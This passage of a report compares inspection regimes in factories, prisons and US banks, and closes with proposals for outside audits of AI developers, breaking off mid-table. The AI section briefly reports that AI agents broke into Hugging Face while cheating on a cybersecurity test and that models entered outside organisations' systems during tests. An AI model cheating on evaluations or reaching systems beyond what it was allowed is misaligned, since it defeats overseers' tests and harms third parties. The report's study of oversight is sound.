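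Unannounced inspections keep managers from preparing for a particular date, but everyone can still be more careful once the inspector arrives. The Harvard team had no announced visits for comparison, so their figures do not measure the effect of surprise.

The Gujarat experiment gives some indirect evidence on whether plants clean up for announced inspections. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters or turn down its boiler for the day, while the colleges repeated the measurements without notice. Under the new rules, which gave auditors good reason to be honest, the announced readings fell within the limit only about 5 percentage points more often than the unannounced ones. Some of that gap was presumably due to auditors who still misreported, so plants seem to have gained little from cleaning up for the day. But the plants also knew that someone might come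 back within weeks, and may have kept the equipment running for that reason. Plants that expected no second visit might have behaved differently.

Accreditation may improve hospitals in the longer run even if the inspection-week effect fades. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 review, found 15 studies in which accreditation had positive effects on patients' outcomes, 5 that found no such effect and none that found overall harm. Several of the favourable studies compared hospitals that complied closely with the standards with hospitals that did not, but a well-run hospital would probably have both closer compliance and better outcomes anyway. A 2024 evaluation, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, followed hospitals over time and found no significant improvement overall. Deaths in hospital rose after accreditation,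 perhaps because accredited hospitals began to receive sicker patients, though the evaluators were not sure of this.

### Making a "yes" less dangerous

A clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh with more than 25,000 workers wanted to know how its supervisors treated people. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) compared different ways of asking. The study was a workplace test of the theory of garbled reports, which Chassang had earlier developed with Padró i Miquel.

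Outside working hours, interviewers from a research institute at BRAC University telephoned workers from two of the company's plants. In the first call they explained the survey and asked the worker when they could talk in private. In the second they asked whether the worker's line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For each type of harassment, the interviewer read out a list of actions, and the worker answered "yes" if any had happened, without saying which. The company's senior managers would see only combined results.

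The researchers tried to recruit 3,578 workers and surveyed 2,245. Most of the others never answered the phone, and 96% of the workers who answered agreed to take part. The analysis covers 2,143 people, mainly because the researchers dropped all the surveys from one interviewer who had entered answers wrongly.

About half the workers answered the questions in the ordinary way. For the rest, the researchers used a method they call hard garbling, in which a computer chose a fifth of the answers in advance to be recorded as "yes" whatever the worker said. The interviewer explained that a "yes" would always stay a "yes" but some people's "no" would become a "yes", so nobody who reported harassment would be the only one recorded as doing so.

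| Harassment by the line supervisor in the past year | Had reported it to the company | Told the interviewer when asked directly | Estimate from garbled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 3.7% | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.9% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

After adjustment, garbling raised reports of all three types by 4.4 to 4.8 percentage points. Relative to the plainest version of the survey, this was an increase of 45% for threats, 290% for physical harassment and 271% for sexual harassment. The last two percentages are so large mainly because hardly anyone reported physical or sexual harassment when asked directly.

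If the garbled figures are right, direct questioning missed about two-thirds of the workers who had suffered physical harassment and nearly as large a share of those who had suffered sexual harassment. The interviewers were independent, spoke to workers in private and promised confidentiality, so the conditions were better than in many audits. The result is probably the best available evidence that private questioning reveals some misconduct that complaints do not, but still misses a great deal.

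The interviewer still heard what the worker said, so garbling protected workers only if the records later leaked or the company acted on them. Its large effect suggests that many workers worried less about the interviewer than about what would happen to their answers afterwards.

### Recovering the true rate

Let *r* be the share of workers who mean to say "yes", and *p* the share of answers that the computer has chosen to record as "yes". The recorded share *s* includes everyone who meant "yes" and a fraction *p* of everyone else:

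*s* = *r* + *p*(1 − *r*)

Rearranging shows why, when *p* is 0.2, subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 0.8 gives the true share:

*r* = (*s* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose that 77 workers in 1,000 want to report sexual harassment, close to the rate in the survey, and that *p* is 0.2. The computer changes about 185 of the other 923 answers from "no" to "yes", so it records about 262 yeses. The formula gives (0.262 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 7.7%. The researchers recover the right rate without knowing which of the 262 people answered "yes" themselves.

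If the list leaked, a supervisor who saw a "yes" beside a worker's name would know only that there was a 29% chance (77 out of 262) that the worker had complained. With direct questions, the chance would be 100%. Garbling also gives workers less reason to stay silent, because the computer may record a "yes" even if they say "no".

The automatic yeses make the estimate noisier. If the computer tossed a weighted coin for each worker separately, the number of automatic yeses would vary, and the total of 262 yeses would typically be off by about 12. The estimated rate would then be off by 1.5 percentage points, which is a lot when the rate is 7.7%. Boudreau and colleagues therefore fixed the number, choosing exactly two answers in every ten beforehand. The total then varies only with how many of the chosen answers belong to people who would have said "yes" anyway, which reduces the typical error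 in the example to about 3 yeses, or 0.4 percentage points.

Fixing the number of automatic yeses could also help an auditor of a small organisation. In the hypothetical community of 40 with eight witnesses, independent coin tosses made a single breach hard to detect because the number of automatic yeses varied too much. If the computer always sets exactly eight answers to "yes", a ninth means that at least one person chose that answer. If each witness is willing to speak with probability 0.15, the auditor would see a ninth "yes" about 64% of the time, compared with 73% for at least one "yes" to direct questions. But garbling nearly quadrupled reports of sexual harassment in Bangladesh. If it raised each witness's willingness in the same proportion, to about 0.56, the auditor would see a ninth "yes" about 99% of the time.

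One drawback is that anyone who sees the results learns that somebody talked, so a vindictive head could punish the whole community. Another is that one person who says "yes" by mistake produces a false alarm. In Bangladesh, 8.8% of the workers in the garbled group got at least one of two questions about the procedure wrong, a rate that would mean three or four people in a community of 40.

In an older method, respondents add the noise themselves. Each person privately rolls a die, says "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise answers truthfully. Boudreau and colleagues rejected this method because earlier research had found that people often ignore the die and say "no". If everyone does this, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. When a computer adds the noise, respondents can't skip that step, but workers have to trust that the researchers set it up as they said. The researchers concede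 that the die may be better for a one-off survey by strangers.

### Rapport and anonymity

Boudreau and colleagues tested two other ways of making workers feel safe. Before the sensitive questions, some interviewers spent extra time chatting about family and hobbies, in either a shorter or a longer version. Others did not ask which production line the worker was on or who supervised them, so that a leaked answer would be harder to trace.

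Neither the friendly conversation nor leaving out the team questions had a clear effect on its own. The conversation changed reports by between −0.9 and +1.9 percentage points, depending on the type of harassment, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Leaving out the team questions raised reports of physical harassment by about 3 points, a borderline significant change, and barely changed reports of the other two types. Workers may have felt that this omission did little to protect them, since the interviewers already had their phone numbers from the company's personnel department.

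Building rapport through small talk seemed to make women somewhat more willing to report threats and sexual harassment, and men somewhat less. All the interviewers were women, and the researchers suggest that small talk with an unknown woman made some men suspicious. But about four-fifths of the workers surveyed were women, so the figures for men are imprecise, and the difference between the sexes could be due to chance.

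The methods may also work better together. When interviewers used garbling, built rapport and left out questions about teams, reports of threats rose by more than the sum of the separate effects. The pattern was similar for physical and sexual harassment, but too uncertain to rely on. Perhaps workers believed that garbling would protect them only once they trusted the person describing it.

Anonymity had a drawback, because without team information nobody can tell whether a problem is confined to a few supervisors. Using responses from workers who gave their team, the researchers estimated that 40% of teams had at least one person who reported sexual harassment, and that only 8% of those teams had a second. They conclude that victims are often isolated, and that a company that waits for two complaints before acting would miss most cases.

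The first half of this conclusion is uncertain because the estimate rests on about seven workers per team, while the teams had about 53 members on average. If 7.7% of a whole team would report sexual harassment, that is about four people, most of whom were not included in the calculation. A victim may well have had fellow victims on the same team. The practical warning still applies to any auditor who interviews a small sample and demands corroboration, because the auditor will often not have interviewed the second witness.

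### Whether the extra reports were true

Nobody had an independent record of harassment at these plants, so the researchers could not check whether the extra reports were accurate. They assumed that workers did not invent accusations, because hardly anyone complained when asked directly and because victims face stigma. They also checked whether ambition might explain the extra reports by looking at workers with at least eight years of schooling, who might gain from a supervisor's downfall. Garbling did not consistently affect these workers more than it affected others.

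Confusion does not explain much of the result either. When the researchers counted everyone who had misunderstood the procedure as a "no", garbling still raised reports by 3.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

Why garbling worked is less clear. The interviewer's explanation included an assurance that it was safe to report a problem. Workers in the other group did not hear this in the same words, though everyone was promised confidentiality. The assurance, rather than the garbling itself, may have made workers more willing to report problems. To test this, the researchers ended with a question that both groups answered directly, about whether the supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers in the garbled group were no more likely to say "yes", which suggests that they had not simply become more trusting. But obstructing leave is less serious than sexual harassment, and the researchers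 accept that they cannot settle the question. They propose a version in which the interviewer gives the same explanation but the computer changes only one answer in a hundred.

The survey also had no consequences for individual supervisors. The company received only totals, so workers had little to gain from a false accusation and supervisors had little reason to retaliate. An auditor who acted on garbled answers would strengthen both incentives. Boudreau and colleagues think such answers could justify sending a supervisor on a training course or looking more closely at a team, but not dismissing the supervisor.

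Supervisors and workers would also learn from experience whether the protection was real. Three of the researchers have run another trial in Bangladesh with a workers' helpline, looking at reporting over a longer period. According to Evidence for Action's *Whistleblowing and Worker Well-being*, the trial randomly assigned whole factories and surveyed workers by phone at the start and five more times over twelve months.

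## Case studies of inspectors in factories, prisons and banks

An experiment can change one feature of an inspection at a time, but a working inspector has to handle them all at once: getting in, interviewing people in private, deciding who reads the report, and protecting interviewees from retaliation. Factory auditors get their powers from commercial contracts, prison inspectors from treaties, and bank examiners from banking law. These differences affect what people tell inspectors and whether anyone acts on it.

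### Supplier audits in factories

Clothing, toy and electronics brands buy much of what they sell from factories they don't own. If one of those factories is found to employ children, the brand's reputation suffers. Many brands therefore write a code of conduct into the supply contract and have auditors check that the factory follows it. The same contract gives auditors the right to question workers. An owner can turn the auditor away, but may then lose the customer. The workers have not signed the contract, so it probably gives them little protection if a manager punishes them for talking to the auditor.

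Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied which auditors find the most violations. One of the world's largest auditing companies gave them its records on condition that they did not name it. They analysed 16,795 audits carried out between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors used a checklist covering matters such as child labour, wages, working hours and fire safety, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

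The researchers compared each factory with itself at different audits, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain the results. The company chose auditors mainly by language and availability, which should have had little to do with the factory's condition that day. If one kind of team recorded more violations than another, it was therefore probably noticing or reporting more of what was there.

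| Feature of the audit | Change in violations recorded per audit |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Nearly 0.5 more |
| Best-trained member has taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more (could be chance) |

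Experience with the company also helped, but each extra year helped less, and the estimates imply that additional years stopped helping after about nine. A postgraduate degree made no detectable difference.

Auditors told the researchers that most workers in these factories were women and talked more openly to female auditors, but that some male managers found it hard to open up to a woman. This may be why mixed teams did at least as well as all-female ones. But female auditors may also have searched more thoroughly or applied the rules more strictly, and the records cannot separate these explanations.

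Who paid for the audit mattered much less than in Gujarat, where auditors hired by the plants hid most of the pollution. One likely reason is that these buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that paid had usually not chosen to buy the audit, so the auditing company had less to gain from pleasing it.

The effects are more noticeable when combined. Under the researchers' model, if a mixed team of newcomers paid by the buyer would record 7 violations, an all-male team with a returning member, paid by the factory, would record about 5.8. Most of this would be cheap to fix. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's summary of the research, recommends rotating auditors so that long-term clients do not capture them. However, managers at auditing companies told Short and colleagues that sending the same person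 back saved time and money, and few saw a problem with it. Buyers could influence who was on the team, but hardly any tried.

These figures show which teams find more, but not how much all of them miss, because nobody independently rechecked the factories the way the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

### False records and coached workers

Announced audits gave factories several weeks' notice, enough time for a manager to send under-age workers home, prepare a false payroll and tell everyone else what to say. The auditing company ran courses on detecting payroll manipulation, and its experienced auditors could tell when a factory used child labour even if no children were present, so both problems were presumably common.

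Coaching is harder to measure. The audit records had no entry for it, so we cannot tell from them how many workers gave answers their managers had prepared. A false payroll may contradict the shipping records or the electricity bill, but a worker who has learned to say "eight hours a day" leaves no such evidence. An auditor might become suspicious if thirty people used the same phrase.

Surprise visits may have made little difference because a factory that always keeps two sets of books is ready at any time. On average, auditors recorded 0.9 fewer violations at a factory's second audit in the sample than at its first, and 2.8 fewer at its fourth. Factories may have fixed the faults, as the buyers hoped, or learned what the auditors looked for.

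Some subjects hardly appear in audit reports. The consultancy BSR analysed three years of reports from Sedex, a platform that suppliers use to share audits with buyers. According to ISEAL's *‘Good intentions are not enough’*, auditors had identified 235,000 breaches, but only 935 (0.4%) were specific to gender. The Bangladesh survey, in which most victims of sexual harassment seem to have kept quiet under direct questioning, suggests that auditors miss many such breaches, though they may also be rare.

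In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a standard for working conditions created by a respected non-profit organisation. Within weeks a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Both were clear breaches of the standard. A manager can unlock a door for the day of an inspection, and then only the people who work there know that it is normally locked. Barred windows are much harder to hide, and the auditors should have noticed them without speaking to anybody. Frightened or coached workers therefore cannot be the only explanation for the failure.

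After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing 1,100 factory workers, many retailers signed a legally binding agreement to pay for repairs and fire safety at their Bangladeshi suppliers' factories. The agreement dealt with a weakness that better auditors could not, since a buyer can otherwise ignore a bad report. The European Union also tried to make buyers responsible, passing a directive in 2024 that would require large companies to look for abuses in their supply chains. In December 2025, however, its negotiators agreed to exempt all but the very largest.

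### Visits to prisons and police cells

The people a prisoner might complain about also control the prisoner's food, safety and sometimes early release. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of almost all European states, set up the European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) to visit prisoners. States that ratify the committee's founding convention agree in advance to let it into any place where a public authority detains people. The committee tells a government before it visits the country, but can then arrive at a particular police station without warning. A government may object to a visit only on narrow grounds, such as national defence or serious disorder in the prison.

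A visit to a country lasts from several days to two weeks. The Council of Europe's *Frequently asked questions* says that delegates interview detainees separately and in private, consult managers and staff, look around for themselves and check the records. Its *Privacy notice* says that they also interview guards confidentially. The right to interview prisoners in private was new when the convention created it.

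The United Nations has a similar system under the Optional Protocol to its Convention against Torture, adopted in 2002. An international subcommittee visits the countries that have joined, and each country must also set up a national body to inspect places of detention. Both kinds of visitor can choose where to go and whom to interview in private. The protocol forbids officials to punish anyone for giving the visitors information, "whether true or false". Without those last words, a prison governor could call a complaint a lie and punish the prisoner for lying.

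The European committee sends its findings to the government in a confidential report, which it publishes only at the government's request. The UN subcommittee follows similar confidentiality rules. If a state refuses to cooperate, both systems allow a public statement, but neither body can impose a fine or dismiss a guard. The European committee describes its role as preventive and leaves national authorities to investigate individual cases.

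This arrangement gives states a reason to admit visitors to their prisons, since a damaging report need not become public. It also lets a government suppress the report. A prisoner who speaks to the visitors gains little, because they will not take up the case themselves and the prisoner may never learn what they wrote.

### Reprisals against prisoners who talked

In January 2015 the European committee warned publicly that officials had intimidated or punished people it had interviewed. DW's *European torture* (2015) lists ten countries where this had happened: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary, Moldova, Russia, Spain, Ukraine and what is now North Macedonia. Agence Europe reported that some prisoners were put in solitary confinement for invented disciplinary or security reasons. Others were given worse cells, lost official support for early release or were assaulted. According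 to the World Socialist Web Site (2015), a prisoner in Ukraine alleged that he was severely beaten after a visit and made to shout to other inmates that he would never again complain to the committee.

If the beating happened as the prisoner said, it was a warning to everyone who could hear it. Officials also threatened some prisoners before they met the visitors, much as Prior Lowth had warned the canons of Walsingham in 1514. The committee knows only of the cases that people dared to report, so reprisals may well have occurred in more than ten countries.

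A private interview keeps what a prisoner says confidential, but staff still know it took place, since a guard usually has to bring the prisoner to the room and take them back. Inspectors can protect prisoners by interviewing so many that nobody stands out, but the committee rarely has time. In its first 30 years it visited more than 3,000 police stations and over 1,200 prisons, according to the Council of Europe's *29th General Report*, and held tens of thousands of private interviews. Even 100,000 interviews would average fewer than 25 per place, and many prisons hold hundreds of people.

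The committee suggested that states make such reprisals a specific crime and forbid prison staff to record the names of those interviewed. The Council of Europe reported that the committee also advocated moving potential victims to another prison, or moving the staff. A ban on recording names would make it harder for senior officials to find out who had talked, but the guards on a small wing would probably remember. Transferring the prisoner may work better, though it could feel like a punishment if the new prison is further from home.

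Nobody has measured how much abuse the visits prevent, and the long-term record is mixed. According to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe’s Committee against Torture warns of deterioration in prison conditions*, the committee was concerned in its report for 2025, published in April 2026, that ill-treatment had returned in places that had made real progress. This at least suggests that visitors are still hearing about abuse.

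### Examiners who work inside banks

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigns permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks. In New York, some have had offices inside the banks they supervise. The AI developer Anthropic has compared its use of outside evaluators to this arrangement. Banks must by law give examiners the information they ask for, so they have better access than a factory auditor or a prison visitor. Examiners can attend meetings, request documents and return the next day with more questions.

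The secrecy rules mainly protect the bank. Examiners may not disclose unpublished supervisory material, because news that a bank is in trouble could lead its customers to withdraw their money. This is a good reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also means that outsiders can rarely judge whether the examiners are doing their job.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises most of Wall Street, failed to catch the problems that led to the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out why. Beim could ask any employee any question, eight senior staff helped him, and the results were to remain secret. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, describes what he learned from interviewing dozens of employees.

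Many examiners had noticed risks building up before the crisis and gave long presentations about them, but according to Beim none of those meetings ended with a decision to act. Examiners were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting their bosses. Managers looked for consensus, and each round of review softened the findings. Some staff had become gatekeepers who protected "their" bank from colleagues with awkward questions. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Capture means that the regulator comes to serve the interests of the firm it regulates.

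Senior officials asked Beim to take that remark out of the report, and he refused. He recommended hiring experts who were willing to be disruptive, and grading managers and staff on their willingness to speak up. Dudley thanked him for the report, and Beim says he never heard from him about it again. The report became public only in 2011, when a commission appointed by Congress released it among hundreds of other documents, and hardly anyone noticed it.

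The secrecy seems to have helped Beim, who says his team felt free to be blunt because nobody outside the New York Fed would read the report. It also kept outsiders from asking, for two years, what the New York Fed had done about the findings. Abbots had a similar advantage when a visitor's findings stayed within the order.

### The Segarra recordings

In October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with 13 years' experience in bank compliance, and placed her inside Goldman Sachs. What she saw worried her, so she bought a small recorder and taped about 46 hours of meetings. Michael Silva, who led the team at Goldman and had been one of Beim's helpers, fired her after seven months. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of the recordings in 2014.

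One set of recordings covers Goldman's January 2012 deal with the Spanish bank Santander, which needed to show regulators that it had enough capital. Goldman agreed to hold some of the shares in Santander's Brazilian subsidiary for a few years, for a fee that Silva put at $40 million. Silva thought the deal was legal but would make Santander look healthier than it was. Segarra found a clause that seemed to require the New York Fed's approval, which nobody had given. When the examiners raised it, a Goldman executive replied that the clause was there for Goldman's benefit, and they did not press further. After the meeting, one examiner worried that tough questions might discourage Goldman from volunteering information, even though the law obliged it to answer. The team discussed sending a letter of concern that would not require Goldman to do anything.

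Segarra's dismissal followed an argument about whether Goldman had an adequate written policy on conflicts of interest. She had to determine whether such a policy covered the whole firm on 1 November 2011. Federal Reserve guidance called for a framework for assessing, monitoring and reporting conflicts throughout the bank. One Goldman executive had told examiners that there was no single policy, and another said that the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. The documents Segarra requested took months to arrive, and those from two divisions dated their first policy to December 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate policy.

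Then a colleague pointed out that the code of conduct on Goldman's website had a section on conflicts. Silva took this as proof that Segarra was wrong, but two compliance experts who had worked as bank examiners told ProPublica that the code would not meet the guidance. In a 40-minute meeting, Silva urged her to change her conclusion. He suggested saying that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy but needed to improve it dramatically, which may have been a fair description. Segarra replied that her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her findings, but that she could not professionally agree to change them herself. Silva fired her a week later. If she had given way, the people above Silva might never have known that the examiner on site disagreed.

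The New York Fed said it dismissed Segarra solely for poor performance and that it gave staff several ways to raise concerns. Goldman said its approach to conflicts of interest had long been comprehensive, and noted that she had unsuccessfully applied for jobs there. A judge dismissed her lawsuit because the facts did not fit the statute she sued under, without ruling on whether the New York Fed had retaliated.

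The recordings are unusually direct evidence, but Segarra chose what to record, and secrecy rules limited what the other side could say. They partly support colleagues who found her abrasive, since she sometimes interrupted people. Her manager advised her to be less definite in her conclusions unless others agreed, which resembled the habit Beim had criticised. In a meeting she taped, specialists assigned to other banks complained of similar obstruction, so the problem was probably not just her personality.

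### Reforms and later surveys

Two months after the recordings appeared, Dudley (2014) defended the New York Fed before a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony on Improving Financial Institution Supervision*. He said that a national committee now made the most important decisions about the largest banks, with only three of its 16 members from New York, so no single regional Reserve Bank could be too lenient. He added that examiners had to move to another bank after three to five years and spend more time at headquarters, and that managers assessed them on whether they voiced their own views. He also cited 36 public enforcement actions since 2009, with $1.2 billion in fines.

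Rotating examiners every three to five years was not new, however, and that is a long time if capture can begin in three weeks. Having examiners spend more time at headquarters may help more, since those who see bank staff every day want to get on with them. Beim himself had recommended in 1997 that continuous monitoring replace the single year-end examination, a change that gave examiners more access but also made them more familiar with bank staff.

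Federal Reserve officials asked their inspector general to examine whether staff felt able to disagree. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist to Increase Employees’ Willingness to Share Their Views* (2016) drew on more than 240 interviews and a survey of 1,029 staff who supervised large banks, 737 of whom completed it.

| Survey question | Share answering favourably |
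|---|---|
| Is it safe to speak at your regional Reserve Bank? | 71.8% |
| Are you comfortable sharing views with its management? | 54.1% |
| Are you comfortable sharing views with the system's decision-makers? | 43.1% |

New York, Boston and Atlanta had mostly below-average results. Staff said they kept quiet because they feared that managers would retaliate in performance reviews, thought speaking up would change nothing, or felt they had to be completely sure before they spoke. These inspectors' reasons were much the same as those that keep members of an inspected organisation silent.

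An earlier, more reassuring internal review found that 95% of the staff interviewed felt able to raise differing opinions, according to a summary by beSpacific, although there was no formal procedure for doing so. The two studies asked different people different questions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Staff may well have been less candid in interviews with their own institution than in a survey for the inspector general.

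### Silicon Valley Bank and the changes of 2025 and 2026

Silicon Valley Bank in California collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's first review (Federal Reserve, 2023) mainly blamed the bank's managers and directors, but also found that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Michelle Bowman, who became the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision in 2025, thought that review was inadequate and hired a consultancy, Starling, to conduct another.

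In September 2026 Bowman announced the review's preliminary finding that supervisors had known, or should have known, about the bank's serious weaknesses by March 2022, a year before it failed. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that the review blamed confusion about who had the authority to decide and a long-standing "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. Beim had found something very similar in New York 17 years earlier.

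The Federal Reserve had not released the full report when Bowman spoke, so outsiders could not check her account of it. They also had reason to question her choice of reviewer. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators complained that Starling had close ties to Randal Quarles, a former vice chair. Earlier reviews had blamed Quarles's loosening of bank rules for the collapse, and Bowman had voted for that change. The new review cleared both Quarles and the rule changes of causing the delays. But it agreed with the 2023 review, led by Bowman's predecessor and opponent, that supervisors had failed to act. Because the two reviews had such different sponsors, their agreement is stronger evidence of that failure than either review would be alone.

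The San Francisco Fed, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, had scored above average in the 2016 survey on speaking up. The survey was years old by the time the bank failed and may have covered different staff, but the result suggests that feeling comfortable speaking up is not enough to make supervisors act on what they know.

To remedy this, Bowman has changed both what examiners look at and who is in charge. In new principles, the Federal Reserve (2025) tells examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Bowman says they had spent too much time on faults in procedure and paperwork, a complaint similar to Michael Power's criticism of audits. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Overhauls Its Approach To Supervision*, the principles also let examiners close a case once the bank's internal auditors confirm that the bank has fixed the problem, provided the internal audit department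 is rated satisfactory. This saves time but returns part of the checking to people who work for the bank.

Examiners now file monthly reports that let them take concerns straight to senior supervisors. In October 2026 Bowman also announced plans for five supervisory regions, each with one leader. Dudley had presented decisions by committee as a protection against capture, but The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* quotes Bowman as saying that the committees became a source of "plausible deniability". Both could be right, because a committee makes it harder for a bank to sway a decision by winning over one person but also makes it easier for members to avoid deciding.

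Other changes may make examiners more timid. Mint's *How Trump’s ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reported in January 2026 that supervisors had sidelined some examiners, or taken them off the job, after banks complained to Bowman. She was also seeking to cut the supervision staff in Washington by 30%. The reports about sidelined examiners came from unnamed people, and some of the banks' complaints may have been justified. But if examiners believe they can lose their post because a bank complains, a monthly form for raising concerns will probably do little to embolden them.

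### Entry, ownership of the report and the informant's risk

| | Factories | Prisons | Large US banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse entry? | The owner, at the risk of losing the customer | The state, by not ratifying the treaty; afterwards only on narrow grounds | Nobody at the bank |
| Who controls the report? | Usually the buyer who ordered the audit | The government | The regulator |
| What does an informant risk? | Mainly dismissal | Violence, isolation or a later release | Mainly a career, for bank staff and dissenting examiners alike |

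Inspectors had the strongest right of entry in banks, but this did not lead to firm action in New York before 2008 or in California in 2022. Informants in prisons have the most to fear and the most explicit legal protection, but officials have punished them anyway.

Whoever controls the report usually has a reason not to act on it. A buyer may not want to give up a cheap supplier, a government runs the prisons it is reading about, and a regulator may look negligent if it admits that a bank it has supervised for years is unsound. The people who spoke to the inspector often cannot find out what happened to their information, so they have little evidence that speaking again is worthwhile.

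In a large inspectorate, a member has to risk telling the inspector, and the inspector then has to risk pressing the matter with superiors. In the hypothetical community of 40, an auditor who interviewed everyone had a 73% chance of hearing about the breach. If that auditor then had only a 50% chance of insisting on it, the chance that it reached anyone with the power to act would fall to about 36%. More interviews could raise the chance of hearing about the breach, but not the chance that the auditor would insist on it. To address this second problem, the inspector general proposed letting examiners who disagreed with their regional bank's findings put their view directly to the decision-makers, which is roughly what Segarra had asked Silva to allow.

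## Proposals and agreements for outside audits of AI developers

Until 2026, AI developers mostly invited outsiders in to test models. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, and several groups tested GPT-5 for deception, hacking and the ability to work independently for long periods. The company also had considerable influence over what the public learned. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it reported testers' findings "where possible and relevant".

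When Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field in December 2025, most testers had no more access than an ordinary customer, contracts were usually confidential, and few assessments covered how a company governed risk.

In the summer of 2026, developers came under pressure to offer more. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and that Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. On 12 September the heads of both companies promised to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside the developer with access to its systems and staff. By then, researchers had published two detailed accounts of what an outside check would need.

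### Designing a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues conclude that no single type of firm is well suited to do the review. The Big Four accounting firms regularly review compliance and know how to protect confidential information, but have little experience of advanced AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but had never done a compliance review when the paper appeared in May 2025. Homewood and colleagues therefore favour combining different types of firm. The developers have since relied mainly on evaluation organisations, which the paper rated joint lowest with consulting firms for experience of compliance work.

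They sort the evidence into four tiers: organisation charts and minutes; records of procedures; staff interviews and day-to-day messages; and the models and their logs. They count casual conversations as a source in their own right. They rate staff interviews as less confidential than message threads or system logs, so a company worried about trade secrets should find it easier to allow interviews than to open its chat channels.

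A reviewer must also turn vague promises into something that can be checked. A framework might promise that a model's safety case (the written argument that it is safe enough) will stay accurate after release. The company or a hired firm could break this promise into specific controls, such as requiring two named people to monitor the safety case, a review of possible threats every quarter, and a team meeting after each release. The reviewer would then test a random selection of the controls. Grading the promise as written would take less work, but two reviewers might disagree about whether the company had kept it. A third option is to rate each process on a five-step scale, from improvised to fully optimised.

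Specific controls make a breach easier to prove, but they are open to Michael Power's criticism of audits. The company usually writes or commissions the controls before the review, and may choose ones that leave tidy records. For example, a team could hold every required meeting and still have an inaccurate safety case.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and domain experts |
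| Evidence | Charts, minutes and public statements | Also records of procedures, and staff interviews | Also day-to-day messages, system logs and model tests |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | A light set of controls | A full set of controls |
| Disclosure | That a review took place | Overall result in public, summary in private | Summary in public, details in private |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its plans | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in key areas |
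| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A company could complete the minimalist version without letting the reviewer question anyone below its senior executives. The public would learn only that a review had happened, which is close to the ceremonial inspection that Meyer and Rowan described. Homewood and colleagues offer the minimalist version as a way to start with few resources. They also point out that confidentiality can make staff and managers more open with the reviewer, as it seems to have done for David Beim at the New York Fed.

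Some of their advice on saving money could weaken a review. They suggest that the company appoint one person to deal with the reviewer, and check its own compliance in advance so that it can fix problems first. Fixing problems is the aim, but the advance check also warns managers, much as bishops warned monasteries, and a single contact can come to control what the reviewer sees.

Companies have reason to be careful about whom they give access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that arose through third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Attackers also target assessors. METR's *Updates* reports that in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

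### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a sound finding about one model may be outdated or irrelevant. A developer can loosen a filter or give a model a new tool the week after the audit. It can also protect its public service well but leave its training computers poorly secured, so a thief could copy the model and run it without the safeguards.

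Their auditors would look at the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and how it uses that hardware, and its governance. Governance includes who makes decisions and what incentives people had when they wrote internal documents, which helps an auditor judge how far to trust those documents. The access that the company grants should include model internals, decision records and staff interviews. If several employees mention a habit of cutting corners in one area, for example, the auditor knows where to look for a technical fault.

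Four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much an audit can establish. A higher level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the safeguards are poor.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Staff interviewed | What auditors can find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
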